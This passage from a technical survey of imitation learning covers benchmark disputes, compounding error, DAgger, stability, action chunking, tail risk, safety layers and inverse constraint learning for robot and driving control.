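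Another option is to fit a model of the expert's density once and keep it fixed. An *energy model* gives each pair a number that is low where demonstrations are common, and a *score model* learns the direction in which the density rises. Either can supply a stationary reward based on log ρ_expert, but maximising that reward alone does not reproduce the expert's behaviour. If the expert spends 70% of its time in one lane and 30% in the other, an exact copy earns an average reward of −0.61, while a learner that always stays in the more common lane earns −0.36. Minimising the reverse KL would also require a bonus for the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, whereas the usual entropy bonus covers only the actions. The fitted density is also mostly unreliable far from the demonstrations, where the learner most needs guidance. A retrained discriminator at least has the learner's mistakes in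 its training data.

EDM, an offline method from 2020, combines behaviour cloning with an energy model of the expert's states. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn clearly beat it on three small control tasks, and that other researchers have questioned part of EDM's theory.

| Method | Data | What it minimises | What remains of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueDICE | Expert transitions, starting states, optional stored experience | Reverse KL | Policy against value function |
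| IQ-Learn, finite actions | The same | Usually χ², minus entropy | None |
| IQ-Learn, continuous actions | The same | The same, or χ² to a mixture | Two networks, but the policy tracks a known answer |
| Arenz and Neumann's bound | Expert pairs, new runs each round | Upper bound on reverse KL | Discriminator retrained between rounds |
| SFM | Expert states, learner's runs | Distance between feature totals | None with fixed features |
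| PWIL | Demonstrations, learner's runs | Upper bound on Wasserstein distance | None |

### Conflicting comparisons

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned a range of algorithms automatically in one experimental setup. Their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods. IQ-Learn's own results, published the same year, also supported non-adversarial methods, but a 2025 comparison by Chirra and colleagues, using the official IQ-Learn code, supports adversarial ones. The table gives returns as a fraction of the expert's. DAIL is the adversarial method whose reward came from a search.

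| Task | IQ-Learn (Garg) | GAIL (Garg) | IQ-Learn (Chirra) | Behaviour cloning (Chirra) | DAIL (Chirra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.93 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.72 |
| Walker | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

IQ-Learn's reported results on the same four robots range from near-perfect to useless, so something outside its objective must matter a great deal. Garg and colleagues used one complete demonstration, adjusted the policy's learning rate to the task and added slowly updated copies of the value network. Chirra and colleagues cite two other papers with similarly poor results for IQ-Learn, one of them by Jain and colleagues, and conclude that non-adversarial methods have stability problems of their own.

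The adversarial baselines deserve the same suspicion. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on the simulated humanoid, GAIL scored 233, IQ-Learn 5,227 and the expert 5,313. Ho and Ermon had reported that GAIL matched their humanoid expert at every dataset size. The two studies used different demonstrations and amounts of practice, but a gap that large suggests that GAIL could have scored higher in the newer test.

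Theory does not settle the matter either. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares upper bounds on how much expert data different methods need. In random environments, the bounds for behaviour cloning and for a model-based adversarial method both grow like 1/ε², where ε is the allowed gap to the expert's return, so halving the gap quadruples the bound. A recent bound for offline methods that learn a general Q-function grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the gap multiplies it by sixteen. Because these are upper bounds, the Q-function methods may need less data than this.

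The newest comparison within the ValueDICE family adds a cost for unsafe behaviour. *DexDICE* (2026) learns offline from two kinds of expert and aims to reconcile safety with performance. Its experiments include behaviour cloning and two variants of DemoDICE, an earlier offline method. Each cell gives the return, which should be high, and then the cost, which should be low:

| Task | Behaviour cloning | DemoDICE-S | DemoDICE-U | DexDICE |
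|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.49 / 2.93 | 0.05 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.95 | 0.15 / 0.95 |
| PointButton2 | 0.41 / 1.58 | 0.21 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.92 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.75 / 4.37 | 0.29 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 4.74 | 0.27 / 0.27 |

Behaviour cloning earns a higher return than DexDICE on all three tasks, but incurs between 1.7 and 16 times the cost. Compared with DemoDICE-S, DexDICE has nearly the same return on PointCircle1 at less than a third of the cost, but on the two button tasks both its return and its cost are higher. DexDICE's figures come from the best value of its tuning parameter.

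## Whether the finished policy recovers from its own errors

Two policies can copy the expert equally well and still behave very differently when they are run, because each action affects the next state. Suppose each step multiplies the van's distance from the expert's path by a fixed factor, and the learner's imperfect steering then adds 0.01 metres.

| Factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
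|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 m | 0.05 m | Never exceeds 0.05 m |
| 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m | Grows exponentially |

The learner's error at each step is the same in all three rows, but the factor depends on how the learner reacts once it is off the path. A learner that steers back by a fifth of its offset at every step has a factor of 0.8, and one that steers away by a tenth has a factor of 1.1. The resulting growth in the offset is known as *compounding error*. Both learners go straight in the middle of the lane, so they match recordings of a perfect driver equally well.

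### The squared horizon

The classical analysis of behaviour cloning counts mistakes rather than measuring distances. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the states the expert would have visited.
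2. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is therefore at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be somewhere the recordings never covered. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

Over a 1,000-step drive with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the learner would average 0.1 mistakes if it stayed on the expert's path, but the bound on the extra cost is 100.

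Some problems come close to this bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. A single mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With the same numbers, the program makes about 47 mistakes on average.

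### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to train the learner on the states it will actually reach.

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by cloning.
2. Run the current policy and store the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.
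5. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The bound for DAgger depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound follows from starting with a drive by the expert and handing it over to the learner one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert, so T handovers add at most uTε. If one wrong turn adds at most 5 to the total cost, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.5. If a wrong turn can put the van in a ditch for the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100.

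The two bounds use different error rates. For DAgger, ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, which may be higher because one policy has to do well in a wider range of situations. The full theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, which a deep network does not have.

Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a policy in a kart-racing game, collecting one lap of about 1,000 images per round. After 15 rounds, the policy never fell off the track. Extra laps by the expert were nearly all alike, so they did not help the cloned policy. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no example of getting free. DAgger's gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, only a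 small part of the input depended on the program's earlier predictions.

DAgger is demanding for the expert, who must label whatever states the learner reaches. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game, so it could label any state. A human driver has to say how they would steer in images from a drive they didn't control, without feeling the effect of the correction. The unfinished policy also has to drive, which is risky on a real road. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes over when the learner goes wrong.

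### When a longer episode costs nothing extra

Cloning can do better than the squared horizon suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the usual probabilistic version, which fits the distribution of whole drives. With n recorded drives and N candidate policies, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a drive is at most proportional to log N / n, with no factor of T. A departure costs at most R, the range of the total reward, and this gives

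return gap ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a million candidate policies, 1,000 drives and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 14% of R, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals the number of steps, T, so the bound grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The older bound is still correct. At a fixed error rate per step, a longer drive accumulates more error. But a longer recording contains more examples, and if the same policy applies at every step, those examples reduce the error rate.

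The result holds only if the expert is one of the candidate policies. If the closest candidate still differs from the expert, that difference can again be multiplied by the horizon T. Using a separate policy for each step also brings back a factor of T. For a stochastic expert, the gap generally shrinks only like 1/√n.

In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not noticeably increase the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. In a bracket-matching task, the gap did grow with length, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. The learner's network had the same design as the expert's, so an exact copy was possible, which is not assured when the demonstrator is human.

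Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on their bound for every set of policies. DAgger can still help on particular problems. In one two-step example, the expert's first action is random in a complicated way, but the second action can correct any first action. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first step, while DAgger can skip that step and learn the correction.

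### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about whole drives requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly in most drives. A learner can do this when the actions are button presses on a game controller. But a steering angle of 10.01 degrees doesn't match one of 10, so a learner using a steering wheel leaves the expert's path at the first step of nearly every drive. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner fits a curve to n exact samples. The learner's average error can shrink like 1/n, but its chance of an exact match at a new point remains zero. Rounding the angles would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors could then compound.

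Their main result is that errors can grow exponentially even when the system settles down by itself and also settles down under the expert. The proof builds on a pair of two-dimensional systems. Here is one such pair, where the state is (x, y) and the policy adds one number to each coordinate:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + first action | −0.9x + 0.6y + first action |
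| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + second action | 0.2y + second action |
| Expert's first action | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's second action | 0.6x | 0 |

Every demonstration starts with x = 0, so the expert's first action is −0.6y in both worlds, x stays at 0, and the recordings are identical. If a small error moves x away from 0, the learner has to respond with some multiple of x, say ax. The next x will then be (1.4 + a)x in world 1 or (−0.9 + a)x in world 2. The best compromise is a = −0.25, but the error still grows by a factor of 1.15 per step in either world. After 50 steps, an error of 0.01 has grown to about 10.8.

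Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds. In world 1, x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back. But the expert's action −0.6y cancels that pull, so a learner that copies it removes the system's own correction without having learned what should replace it.

The full theorem adds a small part of the task that the learner cannot learn perfectly, so that an error always occurs. Over H steps, execution error is then at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable imitation error, until it reaches a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem applies to smooth policies without memory whose randomness is the same in every state. It covers every way of training them from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost. If the system may be unstable without the expert, the multiplier is 2^H for every type of policy.

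| Analysis | What counts as an error | Main conditions | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (Ross and colleagues) | A different action | Fixed error rate per step | Quadratic |
| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | A different action | Expert labels the learner's states and can recover quickly | Linear |
| Cloning (Foster and colleagues) | Any different action in a drive | Expert is a candidate, same policy at every step | None if R is fixed, linear if R = T |
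| Any offline method (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Distance between actions | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, smooth memoryless policy | Exponential in the worst case |

The exponential result describes the worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its gap did not grow. On a system built to be hard, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the cloned policy got worse at the task during training while its validation loss improved. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped them.

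Interaction with the expert can also help when actions are continuous. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies a controller that keeps a plasma stable from incomplete measurements. In this setting, cloning can let errors grow exponentially. With a DAgger-style policy, errors are guaranteed to grow at most polynomially if the policy is sufficiently regular and has a small error on its own trajectories.

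### Incremental stability and Lyapunov functions

A system has *incremental stability* if two runs that start apart, or receive slightly different actions, come back together. In the exponential version, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ below 1 such that

distance after t steps ≤ C × ρ^t × (starting distance) + C × Σ ρ^(t−k) × (difference in actions at step k), summed over steps k = 1 to t.

In the first row of the opening table, C = 1 and ρ = 0.8. With these values, a constant action error of 0.01 moves the runs at most 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 apart.

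Incremental stability can belong to the system alone (*open-loop* stability) or to the system together with a policy (*closed-loop* stability). Compounding error is limited if the learner's own closed loop is incrementally stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total imitation error over the expert's drive, where L is the most the action can change per unit change in the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, the multiplier is 15 for a drive of any length. Stability of the expert's closed loop is not enough, as the two worlds show.

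A *Lyapunov function*, a common tool for proving stability, gives every state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the van with factor 0.8 and no new steering errors, the squared distance from the middle of the lane is a Lyapunov function, because each step multiplies it by 0.64. Finding such a function proves that the van returns from every starting point the function covers, so there is no need to simulate each one. The proof relies on a model of the dynamics, however, and may not hold for the real van if that model is wrong.

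### Building stability into the learner

*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) restricts the search to policies that satisfy a form of incremental stability. It analyses constrained versions of cloning and a DAgger-like method, and shows that the more strongly the expert's system pulls nearby trajectories together, the better the guarantees scale with the horizon. Experiments on an adjustable nonlinear system and a simulated four-legged robot supported this. The constraint is hard to check, however, because someone with only the recordings from the two worlds could not reject an unstable a without also knowing the dynamics.

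The constraint is easier to impose in the special case of robot motion. Methods based on *stable dynamical systems* learn a velocity for every position of the robot's hand, together with a Lyapunov function that must decrease along the resulting path. If the function is the squared distance to the target, the hand must always move closer to the target, so it will still get there after someone knocks the arm aside. However, the hand also can't reach around an obstacle by first moving away from the target, so complicated motions need a more flexible Lyapunov function. The guarantee also assumes that the motors can follow the chosen velocity, and avoiding collisions requires a separate safety layer.

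Another option is to copy how the expert's action changes with the state. In the middle of the lane, the two learners from the opening example both steer straight ahead, but their steering changes by −0.2 and +0.1 per metre of offset. In *TaSIL*, Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a penalty to the cloning loss for differences between the learner's and the expert's derivatives. They prove that if the expert has a suitable form of incremental stability, a small value of the new loss on the expert's trajectories guarantees a small imitation error on the learner's. In simulated robot tasks, the penalty significantly improved cloning, DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adds noise to demonstrations.

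The derivative would also identify the right world in the example above, since it is −1.4 in one and 0.9 in the other. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound, because ordinary recordings don't include derivatives. A control program can supply them, but a human driver cannot write down how their steering would change for each small change in the road. The stability condition in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, which extends TaSIL, is also local, since it requires the expert to recover only from disturbances up to a certain size.

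### Adding noise to the demonstrations

A human expert can reveal the same information by reacting to disturbances. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple way to collect these reactions:

1. Record some of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the others, add a small random push to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out.
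3. Record the action the expert intended, without the push.
4. Train a policy on both sets by ordinary cloning.

In the two worlds, a push would move x away from 0, and the expert's next action would show which world it is. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but he had to work out the corrections himself, whereas here the expert provides them.

The noise doesn't have to explore every state. It enters through the actions, as the learner's errors do, so it spreads the data most in the directions where those errors would have the greatest effect. The analysis assumes that the dynamics and the expert are smooth and that their closed loop is incrementally stable, though the dynamics alone may be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues had reached a related conclusion, that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out.

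Steps 1 and 3 matter because recording the pushed action would teach the policy to copy the noise, and using only noisy drives would create another error. In a nonlinear system, the pushes shift the average path. Zhang and colleagues construct cases where training only on noisy drives keeps the squared trajectory error above a floor proportional to the fourth power of the noise size, even with many demonstrations. Doubling the noise therefore raises the floor sixteenfold.

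On a simulated running robot, large enough noise worked about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies produced poor runs to learn from. One round of data collection is also easier to organise than DAgger's many rounds, but someone still has to decide how much noise to add to a real vehicle's controls while a person is driving it.

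### Action chunking

An *action-chunking* policy observes the system once, predicts several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. Zhang and colleagues explain that ignoring new information in this way can improve stability because the learner's own feedback can amplify errors. Suppose the system multiplies a deviation by 0.8 at every step, but the learner's flawed reaction to each observation multiplies it by 5. If the learner observes at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 5 × 0.8 = 4 per step. If it observes every eight steps, the deviation is multiplied by 5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.84 per chunk and dies out.

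Their theorem applies to systems with open-loop stability. If the chunks are long enough, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, for any horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The chunked policy must also come from a policy that is stable in some model of the dynamics, though that model need not be accurate. The earlier lower bound does not apply because a chunked policy does not depend only on the present state.

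For the theorem to apply, the policy has to carry out the whole chunk; predicting many actions and using only the first does not help. In a difficult simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while the number of actions the network was trained to predict had a smaller effect.

Open-loop stability is plausible for a robot arm whose low-level controller moves the hand to a commanded position. It fails for the van, because if the steering is slightly wrong, the van keeps turning until the driver looks again.

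*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The test changed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. A state counted as stable if the deviation shrank fast enough to at least halve over 24 steps, and as unstable if it grew fast enough to at least double. Across the tasks and data sources, at most 5.5% of states were clearly stable, between 3% and 31% were clearly unstable, and most were neither. Over eight steps, between 40% and 85% were unstable, because deviations grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

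The theorem's assumption therefore seems to fail in many of the states where chunking is used. Part of the reason may be the type of command. If an action moves the hand by a relative distance, a one-centimetre error stays at one centimetre. Chunking probably also helps in other ways. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common argument that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound, and Goyal lists several more, such as a better match to demonstrators whose actions depend on the past.

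Even when the policy chose a new action after every step, Goyal found only 3 to 88 clearly stable states per task. Feedback often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink. The robomimic and MimicGen policies, which covered six of the tasks, had trained on demonstrations without added disturbances. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and the actions that correct them.

### Does distribution matching help?

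Adversarial imitation has an advantage over cloning because the learner practises in the environment. Suppose the learner starts in world 1 with a = −0.25. Its x grows while the expert's stays at 0, so the discriminator learns to attribute large values of x to the learner. Reinforcement learning then favours values of a closer to −1.4, although no demonstration showed that correction.

The theory is consistent with this. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound applies to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, only when the learner cannot interact further with the system. Foster and colleagues note that earlier work proved better horizon bounds for methods that know the system's dynamics or can interact with it. ValueDICE and IQ-Learn are not exempt from the lower bound when they train only on expert recordings, even though their objectives compare whole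 occupancy measures.

The learner learns to recover only from situations that arise during practice. Matching occupancy measures does not constrain its behaviour in states it never visits, so a gust of wind could still push it into a state where its reaction is arbitrary. Occupancy measures also average over many drives, so a policy that leaves the road at the start of one drive in a hundred and never returns can be within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the expert.

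Ghasemipour and colleagues measured higher returns for state matching in undisturbed runs, so their results do not show how the policies react to a push. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared cloned and GAIL-style driving models under deliberate disturbances. The models ran live in an Audi Q8 at three German road crossings. Each model used 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby traffic to predict the car's path over the next 20 time steps, about two seconds. Without disturbances, every model had an average error below 8 centimetres.

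The researchers then changed each input by up to 0.05, in the direction that most increased the prediction error. The table gives the error at the end of the predicted path, in metres, after ten rounds of adjusting the attack:

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, simple network | 5.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Cloned, transformer | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
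| GAIL-style | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

No model was consistently more robust, and the averages were almost identical. Many of the disturbed paths were still smooth enough for a car to drive, but they left the lane or overshot the turn. A limit of 0.05 is also uneven, since it means five centimetres for a distance in metres but something quite different for a heading or a speed.

This is good evidence that adversarial training does not automatically make a network less sensitive to its inputs, but it is weak evidence about recovery, because the predictions never controlled the car and the GAIL-style model trained on recordings rather than by acting in the environment. A direct test would disturb one action while a policy is running and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. Goyal did this for cloned policies, and the same procedure would work for policies trained with GAIL.

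## What matching the expert does not guarantee

A policy can match the expert closely, recover well from its own errors, and still occasionally do serious harm. Rare events have little weight in a divergence or an average return, so training does little to teach the learner to avoid them.

### How many accidents a small divergence allows

Suppose the expert has an accident in one drive in a million. Sort all possible drives into those with an accident and those without, and let p be the expert's accident probability and q the learner's. Pooling outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so the reverse KL between the two distributions over whole drives is at least

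q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The two are equal if the learner's drives have the same distribution as the expert's within each group. With p = 0.000001 and q = 0.012, the first term is 0.113 and the second is −0.012, for a total of 0.101. A learner with a reverse KL of 0.1 may therefore have an accident in about 1.2% of drives, 12,000 times the expert's rate.

The forward KL allows even more. Its two-outcome version is

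p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term is negligible because p is small, and the second is almost exactly −log(1 − q). Setting the second term to 0.1 gives q = 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The table shows the highest accident rate that each divergence allows for the same expert.

| Size of the divergence | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
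| 0.001 | 0.023% | 0.10% |

Most training objectives compare state-action pairs instead of whole drives, so they are looser still.

If the expert's accident rate were exactly zero, a finite reverse KL would rule out accidents by the policy, but recordings cannot show that the expert's rate is zero. The policy can be tested directly, but showing with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test drives without an accident. For one in a million, it takes about three million.

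### Averages and tails

Average return also hides rare harm. A policy that always scores 100 has the same average as one that scores 110 in 99% of episodes and −890 in the other 1%. Someone who tests the second policy on 30 episodes has a 74% chance of seeing only scores of 110 and concluding that it is better.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) measures the tail directly. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst fraction α of episodes. The second policy's worst 1% of episodes average a return of −890, while the steady policy's average 100. At a level of 30%, the second policy's average return rises to 77, because the worst 30% contains 29 ordinary episodes for each disaster. The level therefore has to match how rare the harm is.

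Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built this measure into GAIL. Their learner should have the lowest possible average loss, subject to a CVaR no worse than the expert's. The true loss is unknown, so the discriminator supplies one, and an episode's loss is minus its total GAIL reward. A weight λ combines the two aims into a single score, the average loss plus λ times the CVaR. Each round then has four steps:

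1. Run the policy and calculate the loss of each episode with the current discriminator.
2. Find the worst share α of the learner's episodes, and of the expert's.
3. Update the discriminator to widen the gap between the learner's score and the expert's.
4. Update the policy to lower its own score.

With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, an episode in the worst 30% counts 2.7 times as much as any other.

Lacotte and colleagues also proved that ordinary matching can leave a large difference in tail risk. If the Wasserstein distance between two occupancy measures is at most δ, the CVaRs can still differ by δ/α. At α = 1% this is 100δ, because the whole difference in behaviour may fall in the worst 1% of episodes.

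The tests used four simulated tasks, with noise added because the originals are deterministic. The comparison included GAIL and RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning, 2017), which measures the learner's worst outcomes against the expert's average. The table gives the average return in the worst 30% of episodes, over the last 100 policies of ten training runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
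|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 | −1,527 | −1,419 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

On CartPole, GAIL's average return over all episodes was 89% of the expert's, but its return in the worst 30% was 37% of the expert's. The risk-sensitive version raised that to 71%, but on the other three tasks its lead over RAIL was within the margins of error. Every method did badly on Pendulum.

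These results concern the worst third of episodes, not one-in-a-million accidents. A lower α, meaning a smaller tail, requires much more data. Lacotte and colleagues already used 100 demonstrations, and only one of them would fall in the tail at α = 1%.

### A layer that blocks unsafe actions

A hard limit on the policy's actions can prevent a harm however rarely it would occur. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, added such a limit to GAIL as a *safety layer*, a final stage between the policy network and the car. At each moment it works as follows:

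1. The policy proposes an action, here a forward and a sideways acceleration.
2. The layer divides all possible actions into boxes and tests one action in each. An action passes if some fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, would still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. This worst-case test is a form of *reachability analysis*.
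3. The layer extends each result to nearby actions, using a limit on how quickly the safety margin can change. If the tested action leaves a margin of 0.5 metres and the margin changes by at most 2 metres per unit of acceleration, every action within 0.25 units is safe too. A box counts as safe only if this covers all of it.
4. A proposal in a safe box stays as it is. The layer moves a proposal in an unsafe box to the corresponding place in the nearest safe box.
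5. The layer stores a fallback manoeuvre for the chosen action. If no box passes at the next step, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre.

The guarantee follows from the last step. If the car has one safe action at the start, at every later step it either finds a new action with its own fallback or continues with the old fallback, so it stays safe until the end of the period the check covers.

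Training the policy requires the probability density of the action that the car actually takes, and several proposals can lead to the same action. In one dimension, suppose the box from 1 to 2 is unsafe and the nearest safe box runs from 0 to 1. A proposal of 1.3 becomes 0.3, and a proposal of 0.3 stays where it is, so the new density at 0.3 is the sum of the old densities at 0.3 and 1.3. In general,

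new density at a = Σ (stretching factor) × (old density at the proposal that leads to a), summed over all boxes that contain such a proposal.

The stretching factor is the absolute Jacobian determinant of the inverse mapping. It is 1 for a box that keeps its size and 2 for a one-dimensional box that shrinks to half its width. A simpler layer would move each unsafe proposal to the nearest safe point, but this would concentrate probability on the edge of the safe region and make the density there infinite.

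### Why the layer belongs in training

Training a policy without the layer and adding it afterwards is easier, but the policy may then end up in situations it has never practised. In an example from Geiger and Straehle, a learner occasionally drifts too close to the car ahead. During training without the layer, it gets even closer and learns to drop back. With the layer switched on, the only action the layer allows is to pull onto the side strip. Because the learner has never been there, it has not learned how to return, and it stays there for the rest of the drive.

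Suppose the expert always acts safely, a drive has T steps, and the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures after training is at most ε. If the learner trained with the safety layer, its total cost differs from the expert's by at most 2εT times the largest cost per step. If the layer is added only after training, the difference can grow in proportion to εT², until the learner incurs the largest cost at almost every step. The classical analysis of behaviour cloning has the same quadratic growth in T.

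Geiger and Straehle tested these methods on drone recordings of about 1,500 cars on a straight stretch of motorway. Without a safety layer, GAIL crashed or left the road in 13% of test drives with a Gaussian policy and in 11% with a flow policy. Adding a collision penalty to the reward did not help, and the rates were 22% and 11%. No policy with the safety layer crashed, but policies trained with it imitated less accurately. Their error in the car's predicted position after four seconds was about a third larger than GAIL's. Adding the layer only after training increased the error by a further 1% to 2%, so the quadratic growth was not visible in this test.

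The test set had 300 recordings, and zero crashes in 300 drives is statistically compatible with a crash rate of up to 1%. The mathematical guarantee is therefore the stronger evidence, but it holds only if the layer has a correct model of how the car responds to each action and correct positions for the other vehicles, and if those vehicles stay within the assumed limits. As with a Lyapunov function, a wrong model of the dynamics invalidates the proof. In the experiment, the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react. The simulation also ignored cars once they were behind the learner and left out starting positions that were already unsafe.

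Wide limits on what other drivers might do make the car overcautious, but narrowing them weakens the guarantee. Computing the safe boxes took about 1.5 seconds on a standard processor, which is too slow for a moving car, though Geiger and Straehle expected to reduce this substantially. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. At ten boxes per dimension, two accelerations need 100 boxes, while a robot arm with seven joints needs ten million.

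### Inferring what the expert avoided

Someone has to define a harm before a safety layer can prevent it. That is fairly easy for collisions, but many rules are harder to write down or easy to forget. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever its task. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer such rules from what the expert does not do.

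The evidence comes from opportunities that the expert passed up. If a delivery driver in a hurry never takes a shortcut through a park, the park may be closed to cars. If the same driver never takes a long detour, this reveals nothing about whether the detour is allowed, because there was no reason to take it. Kim and colleagues assume that the expert's reward is known, here a quick delivery, and search for the rule as follows:

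1. Start with a candidate constraint, which assigns a cost to each state and action.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible without a higher cost than the expert's.
3. Choose the constraint that best separates the policies trained so far from the expert, by giving them a high cost and the expert a low one.
4. Return to step 2.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the third step as training a classifier on the states that the learner and the expert visit. The constraint therefore plays much the same role as GAIL's discriminator.

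If the true constraint is among the candidates, with enough rounds one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. This guarantee covers only the policy. The method may still not have found the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well.

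In practice, the search tends to find constraints that forbid too much. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for randomness, so the learner visits every reachable place at least occasionally. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert then forbids every place the expert did not go. A robot with this constraint would avoid broken plates, but it might also never open a cupboard that happened to stay closed in the recordings.

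Demonstrations of different tasks help, because a driver with many destinations has reason to use more roads. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already proposed looking for rules that hold across tasks, such as staying away from the scene of an accident. Identifying the rule exactly is still very demanding. The condition that Kim and colleagues prove sufficient requires as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, each limited by the rule. A small problem with 1,000 states and ten actions would need 10,000 policies.

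Another option is to treat everything unseen as forbidden. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and others (2023) that only lets the learner mix behaviours from safe demonstrations. The method does not require the expert's reward, but a learner restricted in this way may do very badly on a new task.

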